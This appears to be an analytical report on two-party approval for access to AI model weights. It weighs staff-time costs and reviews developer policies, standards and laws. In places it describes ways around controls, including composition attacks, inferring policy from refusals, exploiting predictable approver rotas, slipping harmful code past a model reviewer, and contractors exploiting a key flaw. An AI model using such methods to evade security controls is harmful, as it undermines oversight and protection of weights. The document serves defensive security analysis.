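A second approval takes time from the researcher, who writes the request and may sit idle until the answer comes, and from the approver, who has to stop other work to read it. During an outage, customers wait too. It helps to count these losses of time separately, because a change that reduces one can increase another.

The rule takes little time for copies and exports because they are rare. If a developer handles one such request a week, and the requester spends half an hour writing it and three approvers spend an hour each on it, the total is 3.5 hours a week. Most of the time lost to the rule comes from requiring approval for time-limited access, which researchers may need every few days.

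### The hours in a week of requests

Suppose 200 researchers each request two hours of access three times a week, each request takes two minutes to write, and a single approver takes three minutes to review it. The 600 weekly requests would take 20 hours to write and 30 hours to review, or 50 hours of work in total.

If the answer takes 20 minutes on average and the researchers do nothing in the meantime, they lose another 200 hours. The total of 250 hours is about 3 percent of the 8,000 hours that 200 people work in a 40-hour week. Halving the wait would save up to 100 hours, while cutting each review from three minutes to two would save only 10 and might make approvers careless. The 200 hours are an upper limit, since many researchers will answer email or work on something else while they wait.

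Interruptions also take up approvers' time. With five approvers, each receives a request every 20 minutes. If getting back to work takes five minutes each time, the approvers lose 50 hours a week on top of the time they spend reviewing. Answering requests in hourly batches would save about 33 of those hours, but the average wait would rise to about half an hour, and researchers who sit idle would lose another 100 hours. Batching makes sense only if most researchers have other work to do while they wait.

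Two larger changes reduce the number of requests. A longer grant lets one request cover a week. A vetted interface, which lets researchers use a model without direct access to its weights, could make some requests unnecessary. In the table, we assume that the interface replaces four fifths of the requests and that the remaining 120 come from 40 researchers.

| Arrangement | Requests a week | Writing and reviewing | Waiting, if everyone sits idle | Total |
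|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three requests per researcher | 600 | 50 hours | 200 hours | 250 hours |
| One week-long grant per researcher | 200 | 17 hours | 67 hours | 83 hours |
| Four fifths of requests moved to an interface | 120 | 10 hours | 40 hours | 50 hours |
| Both changes | 40 | 3 hours | 13 hours | 17 hours |

The week-long grant is the worse option because a thief with the researcher's account could reach the weights for 168 hours a week instead of six. One request for three two-hour windows at stated times is better. It saves just as many requests and keeps the exposure at six hours, although the approver has to judge the third session before anyone knows the results of the first.

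The interface gives up much less security, provided the reviewers have checked its functions well, but someone has to build it. That might take two engineers six months, or about 2,080 hours. If researchers sit idle while they wait, the interface would save that much time in 10 weeks. If they never sit idle, it would save only 40 hours a week and take a year to make up the time.

### What code review suggests about the real figures

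No AI developer appears to have published measurements of how much staff time two-party control takes. The closest evidence comes from code review, in which one programmer must approve another's change before it takes effect.

*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analyzed about nine million code changes made at Google between January 2014 and July 2016, before AI wrote much code. The median review took less than four hours. Developers waited a median of less than an hour for a first response to a small change and about five hours for a very large one. Earlier research found median approval times of about 15 to 20 hours at AMD and in three Microsoft projects. Google's developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing. In the example, five approvers would spend six hours each.

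An approver of access should be faster than a code reviewer, because the approver only checks a few fields and accepts or refuses, while the reviewer has to read the changed lines and often asks for revisions. But a programmer can start the next task while a change is under review, whereas a researcher can't begin an experiment that needs the weights until access is approved. Google's developers also associated delays with geographic and organizational distance between author and reviewer, so approvers from outside the requester's team, though more independent, will probably be slower. If approval took four hours instead of 20 minutes, researchers would wait a total of 2,400 hours a week for the 600 requests and would have to plan their access a day ahead.

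*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened at a software company when review requests grew faster than the number of reviewers. In June 2025 the company told its engineers to double their output of code changes with AI. By April 2026 it was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Humans reviewed 68 percent of changes, down from 89 percent, and commented on 21 percent, down from 39 percent. The typical reviewer commented on about as many changes as before but approved twice as many without comment. Changes that the company attributed to AI took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to final acceptance.

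Requests for weights won't necessarily grow with the amount of code, but they could if AI agents start asking for access to run experiments. If requests multiplied by 3.1, reviewing in the example would rise from 30 hours a week to 93, and reviewers would be more likely to approve requests by habit. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of code changes that engineers later reversed. That is somewhat reassuring about code, but not about weights, because nobody can reverse a theft. Their advice that companies should decide in advance what may skip human review, and then monitor whatever skips it, still applies to weights.

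### Cheaper approvals and the security they give up

**Automatic checks** weaken the rule least, so a developer should start with them. Software can return a request with a missing field or a closed project ticket before any approver sees it. If one in five requests has such a fault, this saves six hours of reviewing a week, and a human still decides on everything that passes. The main risk is that the software explains too much. Barrett and colleagues warn that people can work out an access policy from detailed refusals and then write a request that gets around it. They suggest that a company new to such controls give refused staff only a reference code, which a support team can look up. This is safer, but staff then have to wait for the support team.

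Google Cloud lets customers have a program or an AI agent approve requests after checking the ticket. This removes the wait for a person, but anyone who can create a convincing ticket can then get access alone. Google is stricter with its own staff, who, according to Google Cloud, cannot access customer data until another person approves.

**Advance approval** suits jobs that researchers run repeatedly, such as a nightly safety test. Two people approve the script once, and the server runs it without a new request as long as its hash has not changed. If a quarter of the 600 requests are for such jobs, the developer saves about 12 hours of work and up to 50 hours of waiting a week. However, nobody reviews the individual runs. A script that accepts a destination or file name as input can do something its approvers never considered, so they should fix those values too. Thiergart and colleagues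 also describe *composition attacks*, in which someone extracts data by combining individually authorized operations. The developer should therefore limit the combined output of all approved jobs and let each approval expire after a few months.

**Tiers of sensitivity** remove the approval step for models that matter less. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, everyone in a company can read public data, only groups with a business purpose can read sensitive data, and nobody has permanent access to highly sensitive data. An AI developer could give a team standing access to its small experimental models. But the developer may put a new model in the wrong tier, because it may not know what the model can do until staff have tested it. New models should start in the top tier, and moving one down should take two people. Otherwise, an insider could relabel a frontier model as an experiment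 and copy it without approval.

**Rotas** reduce waiting without removing any approvals. Sadowski and colleagues describe how many Google teams assign code reviews to their members in turn, allowing for workload and vacations. If an approver on duty answers within five minutes instead of 20, total waiting in the example falls by up to 150 hours a week. Reviewing all 600 requests would take 30 hours, too much for one person to do comfortably, but one person could handle the 120 that remain after the interface takes over the rest.

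However, a rota is predictable. If five approvers take one day each, a requester with an accomplice among them only has to wait for the accomplice's day. A developer could use the rota for short periods of access on systems that limit output, and keep choosing approvers for copies and exports at random from the whole group.

Some delay comes after approval. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) separates the wait for a first response from the wait between a code change's acceptance and its merging, and suggests that merging changes automatically on acceptance could eliminate unproductive time. In the earlier example of a 1-terabyte copy, the last executive approved at 16:00 and the engineer started the transfer at 9:00 the next day. An automatic start would have saved 17 hours, but it would also have removed the overnight period in which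 an approver could have withdrawn consent. Automatic starts therefore suit time-limited access better than exports.

### Emergency access

In an outage, the length of the delay matters more than the number of staff hours. A service guaranteed to be available 99.99 percent of the time can be down for only about 53 minutes a year. Three emergencies with a 20-minute wait for approval would use up all of that, even without counting repair time. Emergency access avoids the wait by skipping normal approval, but it sets off an alarm and requires a later review. Barrett and colleagues call it *breakglass*, after fire alarms behind glass.

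Barrett and colleagues would generally restrict emergency access to the team responsible for keeping the service running. For weights, the developer can narrow this to the engineers on call that week and to tasks such as restarting a server or restoring an existing copy, but should still forbid exports. Barrett and colleagues also recommend that emergency access to a company's network work only from specific rooms with extra physical protection. That is a strong safeguard against a stolen account, but an engineer who has to drive to the office at night may lose more time than the emergency route saves.

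Most emergencies do not require anyone to act alone. The developer can keep two engineers on call and let one approve broad access for the other within a minute or two, without the usual ticket. One person needs to act alone only when the second is unreachable or the approval system has failed, for instance after a faulty update that blocks every request. The emergency route for acting alone must therefore work without the approval system, and the teams that depend on this route should test it regularly.

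The alarm should immediately reach security staff outside the engineer's team who can end the session. Even a five-minute response may be too slow to protect weights, because a 10-gigabit-per-second line can carry 375 gigabytes in that time, more than the 4-bit version of the example model. Emergency access should therefore suspend the wait for approval but keep the limit on output, since an engineer can restart a server through a very slow connection.

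Barrett and colleagues describe how a team at Google might review the past week's emergency access at its weekly meeting. Teammates know the work well enough to notice when someone keeps opening a system they do not need. A separate central team looks for break-ins, because an intruder may do only one or two odd things in each team's systems. A week is too long to wait for the first check when weights are involved, so security staff should check within a day whether the emergency was real and how much data left the server. The team can discuss at its next meeting why the normal route was too slow. Fast follow-up is feasible in a large organization. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* describes a trial in which an academic medical center emailed 219 employees on the same night that its monitoring system flagged them for opening patient records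 without permission.

Hospitals also show how an emergency route can become the normal one. Many let staff authorize themselves to open a patient's record when treatment cannot wait. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which some 12,000 staff, about 45 percent of all users, had opened about half of 100,000 patient records this way. Many of them probably had good medical reasons, but when staff use the emergency route for half of all records, reviewers can learn almost nothing from its use.

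A developer can detect the same drift by tracking the share of weight access that uses the emergency route. With 120 normal requests and 12 emergency uses a week, the share is 9 percent, which is far too high for a route meant for rare failures. Emergency access during office hours, when approvers are available, or without a matching outage suggests that people are avoiding the wait. Barrett and colleagues would see repeated emergency access for the same task as a sign that the task needs a safer normal procedure. They warn that emergency access can become "an everyday occurrence" without a culture that takes reviews seriously.

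At SL5, RAND puts security well ahead of availability. For example, it bans connecting outside devices to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in a live service. A developer at that level has to accept some longer outages.

### How much of the cost is avoidable

When Anthropic proposed two-party control in 2023, it acknowledged that security can interfere with productivity but expected that creative solutions could limit the effects. It also thought that even new AI developers without a large company's resources could implement such controls. Anthropic was still introducing them itself and gave no measurements. A year later, RAND reported that the most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those expected to greatly harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Its experts differed widely on how useful, necessary or expensive the measures would be.

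These views mostly concern different measures, so they conflict less than they seem to. RAND introduces multi-party authorization at SL3, where the experts disagreed mainly about details. Anthropic's optimism about that measure is plausible. In the example, moving routine work to an interface cuts the time spent from 250 hours a week to 50, and every remaining request still gets a second approval.

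It is harder to be optimistic about the strictest measures. In their draft standard for SL5, Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive coding on systems with direct access to the weights, and require staff to test and sign all code before it runs there. A researcher who makes 20 small changes a day and waits 20 minutes for each to pass would spend almost seven hours waiting. The draft eases this by letting AI models run research experiments in confined environments elsewhere on the isolated network. But model training and research into models' internal workings stay on the restricted systems, because both need the weights.

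## What AI developers, standards and laws say about two-party control

To judge a developer's claim of two-party control, outsiders need to know which operations require a second approval, who may give it, whether the developer expects the rule to stop its own staff, and what evidence supports the claim. Anthropic has been fairly clear about which operations are covered and whether it expects the rule to stop its own staff. It has been vaguer about who may approve, and it has published little evidence.

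### Anthropic's rule from 2023 to 2026

When Anthropic proposed two-party control in 2023, it pointed to similar rules in manufacturing, food, medicine and finance. It also suggested that governments require two-party control of the AI companies and cloud providers they buy from. Many frontier developers rent computing power from US cloud providers, so Anthropic expected a purchasing requirement to work much like regulation of the whole market, and to be possible sooner.

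Anthropic has described the rule at least three more times since. In October 2024 it included the rule in a non-binding plan, which is still on the page where it records changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) described the system as already operating. In February 2026 Anthropic listed it in the first of its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models every few months.

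| Description | Access that needs a second approval | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023, proposal | Any access to critical production systems | A coworker |
| October 2024, plan | Access to weights | An employee |
| May 2025, in operation | Access to weights | A second party |
| February 2026, in operation | Access to weights "and other sensitive resources" | A second employee |

The 2023 proposal was the broadest. By 2025 Anthropic described two-party control only for access to weights. For code, it described a looser arrangement in which some changes to sensitive repositories need additional reviews. The 2026 wording is broader than the 2025 description, but how much broader is unclear because "other sensitive resources" could cover many resources or very few.

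All four descriptions concern access, and none mentions a separate approval for copying or exporting weights. RAND's SL3 rule requires several people to approve each full copy, which is more than Anthropic has described. The February 2026 list does include one control aimed directly at copying, a technical restriction that prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. An authorized export would presumably need an exception, and Anthropic does not explain who grants one.

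### The system Anthropic put into operation

Anthropic introduced the 2025 system as part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards that it first applied to Claude Opus 4. To get access to weights, an employee logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets authorization from a second party at the time of the request. The permission ends automatically after a limited period. Anthropic expects the system to reduce the amount of activity its security staff have to monitor and the chance that a thief who takes over one account will reach the weights.

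The description leaves out how long the period lasts, whether the second party may belong to the requester's team, and whether the requester can choose whom to ask. That choice alone can matter a lot. In the earlier example, where each approver let through 10 percent of bad requests, a requester who could try all five succeeded 41 percent of the time. In 2026 Anthropic withheld part of its description of the control for public safety. It has some reason to be discreet, because knowing who the approvers are would help thieves. Publishing the number of people who can request access, or the share of planted requests that approvers refuse, would help thieves much less and would help outsiders judge the rule.

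Alongside two-party control, Anthropic limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. It called these limits preliminary and hoped eventually to make them low enough that stealing a model before anyone noticed would be very difficult. How low they must be depends on how quickly staff would notice a theft. For the 1-terabyte example model, the limit of about 9 megabits per second calculated earlier is enough if staff would notice within a day, but it must be about 0.3 megabits per second if they would need a month. Anthropic has published neither its actual limits nor how quickly its staff would notice a theft. It found that setting the limits forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect intrusions.

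The data limits and the second approval protect against different failures. Once a coworker has approved access, only the data limits prevent a dishonest engineer from copying all the weights. By February 2026 Anthropic also required privileged cloud accounts to authenticate again every hour. This requirement does little to stop someone who has already prepared the transfer, because a 10-gigabit-per-second line can carry 4.5 terabytes in an hour.

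As of 2025, Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, "especially for less sensitive files." This wording may mean that Claude also helps review changes to sensitive files. If so, a programmer who gets a harmful change past the model might be able to bypass the approval step and reach the weights without a human noticing. Anthropic requires additional reviews and cryptographic signatures for some changes and describes Claude as supplementing its code review, so the company would need to confirm whether this weakness exists.

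Anthropic also requires partners that host its models to have equivalent security, including code review by more than one person, protections against insiders, and "access approval controls for model deployments." The last requirement comes close to a rule for exported weights, but it does not establish that two people must approve, or that a partner needs approval for each further copy.

### The evidence Anthropic offers

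Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it still had exceptions and bypasses to resolve and reduce, and that it wanted to better measure whether staff closed exceptions on time. It did not say how many exceptions there were, how old they were, or whether any of them let people access weights without a second approval.

Its other evidence concerns the security program as a whole. Outside auditors reviewed the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements, the company holds several standard security certifications, and hired testers simulate attacks. At the time, 5.2 percent of employees worked on security or closely related tasks. This makes it more likely that someone competent has examined the approval system, but it does not measure how well the approvers do their job.

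Later rules could produce better evidence. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of the company's framework for catastrophic risks, outside reviewers of a Risk Report receive a version with only legally required redactions. They could therefore read what Anthropic withheld about two-party control and comment publicly on whether the redactions were justified. However, this review is mandatory only when a heavily redacted report covers models that can automate AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, requests one. Anthropic also commissions a third-party review about once a year of whether it followed its own procedures, not how well they work.

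### Insiders who can request access

A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, 2025) distinguishes *basic* insiders, who have neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights, from *sophisticated* insiders, who have persistent access or can request time-limited access. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders but excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the scope of its ASL-3 security standard.

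In this definition, "sophisticated" refers to a person's access, not skill. At the hypothetical developer from earlier, 120 people could reach the weights. Eight had standing access and 45 could request it, so at least 53 would count as sophisticated insiders, including any new employee allowed to request access. The other 67 were administrators, programmers and cloud staff who could give themselves access, and many of them would also count if they worked on machines that process weights.

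Under this definition, basic insiders cannot request access, so approvers only consider requests from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's two-party control therefore applies only to employees against whom the company does not claim to be protected.

A reasonable explanation is that the standard's scope describes which attackers Anthropic believes its safeguards as a whole would probably stop, and a single safeguard can still hinder attackers outside that scope. Requiring a second approval makes theft harder for a dishonest researcher, though the researcher might get approval for real work and copy the weights during the session. It also hinders a criminal group, which is within the scope, if the group has stolen a researcher's account. But anyone who cites Anthropic's two-party control as proof that no single researcher could steal its weights is claiming more than Anthropic does.

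Anthropic says that until May 14, 2025, its policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." The company described broadening the exclusion as a minor revision. At the hypothetical developer, the old wording would have excluded only an employee working for a state, if there was one, while the new wording excludes at least 53 people. The change made the ASL-3 standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic activated it.

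ASL-3 also differs from RAND's SL3, despite the similar names. RAND says a system at SL3 should withstand insiders, among other attackers. A developer could meet Anthropic's 2025 standard and still fall short of SL3 on insiders, the threat that a two-person rule most obviously addresses.

When Anthropic announced its ASL-3 safeguards, it said it would keep improving its defenses against more sophisticated insiders. Nine months later, in its February 2026 Risk Report, it still treated those insiders as out of scope. It said that defending against them and against the most capable states would take more security investment than it had made.

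### The dispute over data-center staff

Anthropic's 2025 policy includes corporate espionage teams among the attackers within scope. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose cloud services run Claude. Technicians at those companies have physical access to the machines, and executives can give the technicians orders. If such people could take the weights, Anthropic would be breaking its own policy.

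Anthropic's side replied that this threat is out of scope and that the May 14 change makes this clear. On that reading, a data-center technician is a sophisticated insider because they have access to systems that process weights. The critic objected that having access to a machine is very different from having authorized access to the weights on it. The critic also thought the reading left hundreds of people out of scope, many of them outside Anthropic and with competing interests, which a reader of the policy would not expect. Neither side persuaded the other.

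The text partly supports each side. The definition refers to "access to systems that process model weights," which fits a technician at a cloud provider. But the 2025 policy attaches the definition as a footnote to the words "internal employees," and a Google technician is not an internal employee of Anthropic. The policy lists corporate espionage teams separately, with no such footnote. A reader of the main text alone would probably expect protection from a rival company's spies even if the rival also owned the data center. Anthropic could have avoided the dispute by stating whether the definition includes cloud providers.

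Whichever reading is right, a second approval inside Anthropic would not stop a technician who reads weights from a running server, because the technician never asks Anthropic for access. Protection has to come from the partner's own two-person rule for its data centers or from confidential computing, which is weakest against people with physical access. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) added goals for data-center security to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned improvements, because it is building its own data centers. Moving models there would reduce the number of outsiders near the machines, but more of the people near them would be Anthropic insiders.

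### Limits up to the chief executive

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy. It dropped the lists of required controls, which it had found too rigid, and separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, keeps this structure.

Anthropic itself plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 safeguards. The plan mentions "a number of noteworthy security controls" but doesn't name two-party control, which is covered through the Risk Report instead. Anthropic promises either to keep its practices in line with what a Risk Report describes or to report noteworthy changes, and to try hard to prevent lasting changes from significantly raising the risk. It could therefore replace two-party control, but it would have to disclose a noteworthy change, usually in the next Risk Report. These reports appear every three to six months,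 so outsiders might learn of the change months after it took effect.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go much further on insiders. They apply once AI systems can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in sensitive fields, including AI itself. Anthropic thinks a developer should then make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. Making that argument would probably require limits on everyone who works for the developer, including the chief executive and the engineers with the most access. Anthropic also expects it to require security roughly in line with RAND's SL4.

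Anthropic's recommended limits on the chief executive are meant to stop people from getting around a company's internal rules for using its models, which covers misuse and unauthorized modification as well as theft. A developer could meet the recommendation with compartments, controls, monitoring or some combination of them. A rule that no executive can export weights alone would fit, but Anthropic does not specifically ask for it.

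Anthropic also does not commit to following these recommendations regardless of what others do. It reasons that the total danger depends on several developers, and that if one paused to add safeguards while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. But it says it will aim to follow the recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

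thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, approved of the recommendation on insiders but found it surprising that Anthropic would not try very hard to meet a standard it thinks everyone should meet. The post's summary of version 3.0 is: "This is a plan of action, not a set of commitments." It also points out that Anthropic itself judges whether its arguments for safety are strong enough.

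Anthropic's reasoning is plausible for SL4 as a whole, which could slow research considerably, but much less convincing for copies and exports. In the earlier estimate, approving one such request a week took 3.5 hours of staff time, which would not make any developer fall behind its competitors. Anthropic could commit unconditionally to a rule that nobody, including its chief executive, may copy or export weights without another person's approval, and make only the more burdensome measures depend on what its competitors do.

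### What Anthropic reported later in 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a company-wide effort, begun in April, to harden its systems. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. The reported results included fewer human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, and computing clusters set to block all outgoing traffic by default.

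In 2023 Anthropic described a design in which nobody has persistent access to critical systems, and in 2024 it planned to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights. The reduction shows that it still had standing accounts almost three years after the first proposal. Some may have been for customer data only, and programs that run a model need continuous access to its weights. Anthropic gave no count from before or after the reduction. The National Security Agency could not support its own claims of reduced access because it lacked such counts, although Anthropic may well have the numbers and have chosen not to publish them.

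Blocking outgoing traffic by default is a clearer improvement on the preliminary limits of 2025, since staff have to permit each route before anyone can use it. But if one network administrator can permit a route alone, that person can enable a transfer of the weights, so changes to the list of permitted routes should require a second approval as much as access to the weights does.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a target of July 1, 2027 for achieving a strong majority of a list of security improvements. Anthropic also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 1, 2027, and to use AI to search them for threats, including worrying behavior by human and AI insiders. These records could show that a requester did something other than what the coworker approved. However, copying 1 terabyte over a fast line takes less than 15 minutes, so an overnight analysis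 would detect a theft only after it had happened. If a Claude model searches the records for misconduct by other Claude models, Anthropic also needs a way to check the model doing the search.

The most ambitious security project, described in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), was a plan to simulate, at very small scale, how the company would work with isolated networks, limited remote connections and matching physical security, and to find out how much productivity it would lose. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It had concentrated on lost productivity and done little on physical security, so the project provides more evidence about whether researchers could work this way than about whether a thief could get in. Measurements of the lost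 productivity would help other developers plan, because almost no figures have been published.

Two-party control over weights does not restrict who can send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. In a separate incident, a few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used them for unassigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The route stayed open for several weeks and, for about two of them, gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic closed it on the day it learned of the problem and reported that nobody had taken weights.

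### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

OpenAI was also early to name the practice. In a June 2024 post about the security of its research infrastructure, it wrote that access to storage containing research model weights required multi-party approval, and that permissions for sensitive resources expired after a set time. Like Anthropic's control, this one covers access to storage, which is broader than permission to make one copy. The number of vetted people is also unclear, because "multi-party" could mean two approvers or a requester and one approver. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties the required protection to how dangerous a model's capabilities are. This helps outsiders see when security must increase, but is much less helpful for seeing who must agree to a transfer.

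Google DeepMind also matches security levels to capabilities. In 2025 its Frontier Safety Framework recommended roughly RAND's SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and higher levels for models that could accelerate or automate AI research. RAND adds insider threats and multi-party authorization only at SL3, so a developer that followed the recommendation exactly could let one employee copy a model that helps people build weapons.

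Google may well do better in practice, because it already uses multi-party authorization elsewhere. This is good evidence that it has the tools and experience, but only indirect evidence about how it controls access to its model weights.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 limits who can access a model instead of requiring multiple approvals. It restricts access to a core research team for models in its "high" risk category and to a small number of experts for those in the "critical" category, with protections against theft in both cases. This reduces the number of potential thieves, but each person with access may still be able to act alone. How strict the limit is also depends on whether Meta counts administrators and cloud staff, who made up most of the people missing from the hypothetical developer's official list.

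In its August 2025 framework, xAI promised security strong enough to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. The advantage of promising a result rather than a list of controls is that xAI cannot keep the promise by following a procedure that fails. But outsiders can hardly test the promise until a theft becomes public, and it is unclear whether "non-state attacker" includes xAI's own engineers.

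Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in February 2025. Microsoft scales its security to a model's assessed risk, and Amazon commits not to deploy a model that crosses a critical threshold without adequate safeguards. Amazon also sells an approval service, but as with Google, having such a system does not commit the company to using it for model weights. A customer or investor could ask either company for a list of the operations that need a second person, since a general description of its security would not show whether copying weights is one of them.

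### Standards that name a second person

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues is the most specific of the published standards on two-party control. It requires, for example, that one of the two people who carry out an operation on weights be a custodian. But it is still a draft, it is meant for defending against the most capable states, and it provides no evidence that anyone has built what it specifies.

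Anthropic says its security program incorporates standards from NIST's catalog. That is a reason to expect sensible controls in general, but it doesn't mean that a particular copy or export needs dual authorization, because each organization decides which commands require it.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to show compliance, but Meta declined to sign it.

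Signatories to the code must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders. They also agree to a list of measures for unreleased weights, including a register of everywhere the weights are stored, encryption, limits on how many people have direct access, and background checks on people who could obtain that access. Most of these measures support a two-person rule, and a developer could use the register as a starting point for matching copies to approvals. But the code does not require a second approval, and a signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

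The requirement to include insiders in the goal could make definitions such as Anthropic's harder to justify, since Anthropic has signed the code, which does not distinguish insiders who can request access from those who cannot. A company that defended only against insiders who cannot request access could say it had addressed insider threats, but a regulator might reasonably ask why it had left out the employees best placed to steal the weights.

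### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties." The law leaves the choice of practices to the developer and does not require two-party control.

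The law can still make two-party control binding on a developer that chooses to describe it in its framework. A developer that promises two people will approve every export, then lets one person export a model, violates the framework and risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague descriptions such as "we restrict access to authorized personnel", which are hard to violate but give the public almost no information.

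Anthropic states in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses the requirements of laws such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. The compliance framework may therefore matter more legally than the policy, and it is the first place to check which of Anthropic's promises about weights California could enforce.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Unauthorized access to weights, or their theft, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended treating the unauthorized removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. That would suit weights better, because the developer cannot recall a stolen copy and the harm may come long after the theft.
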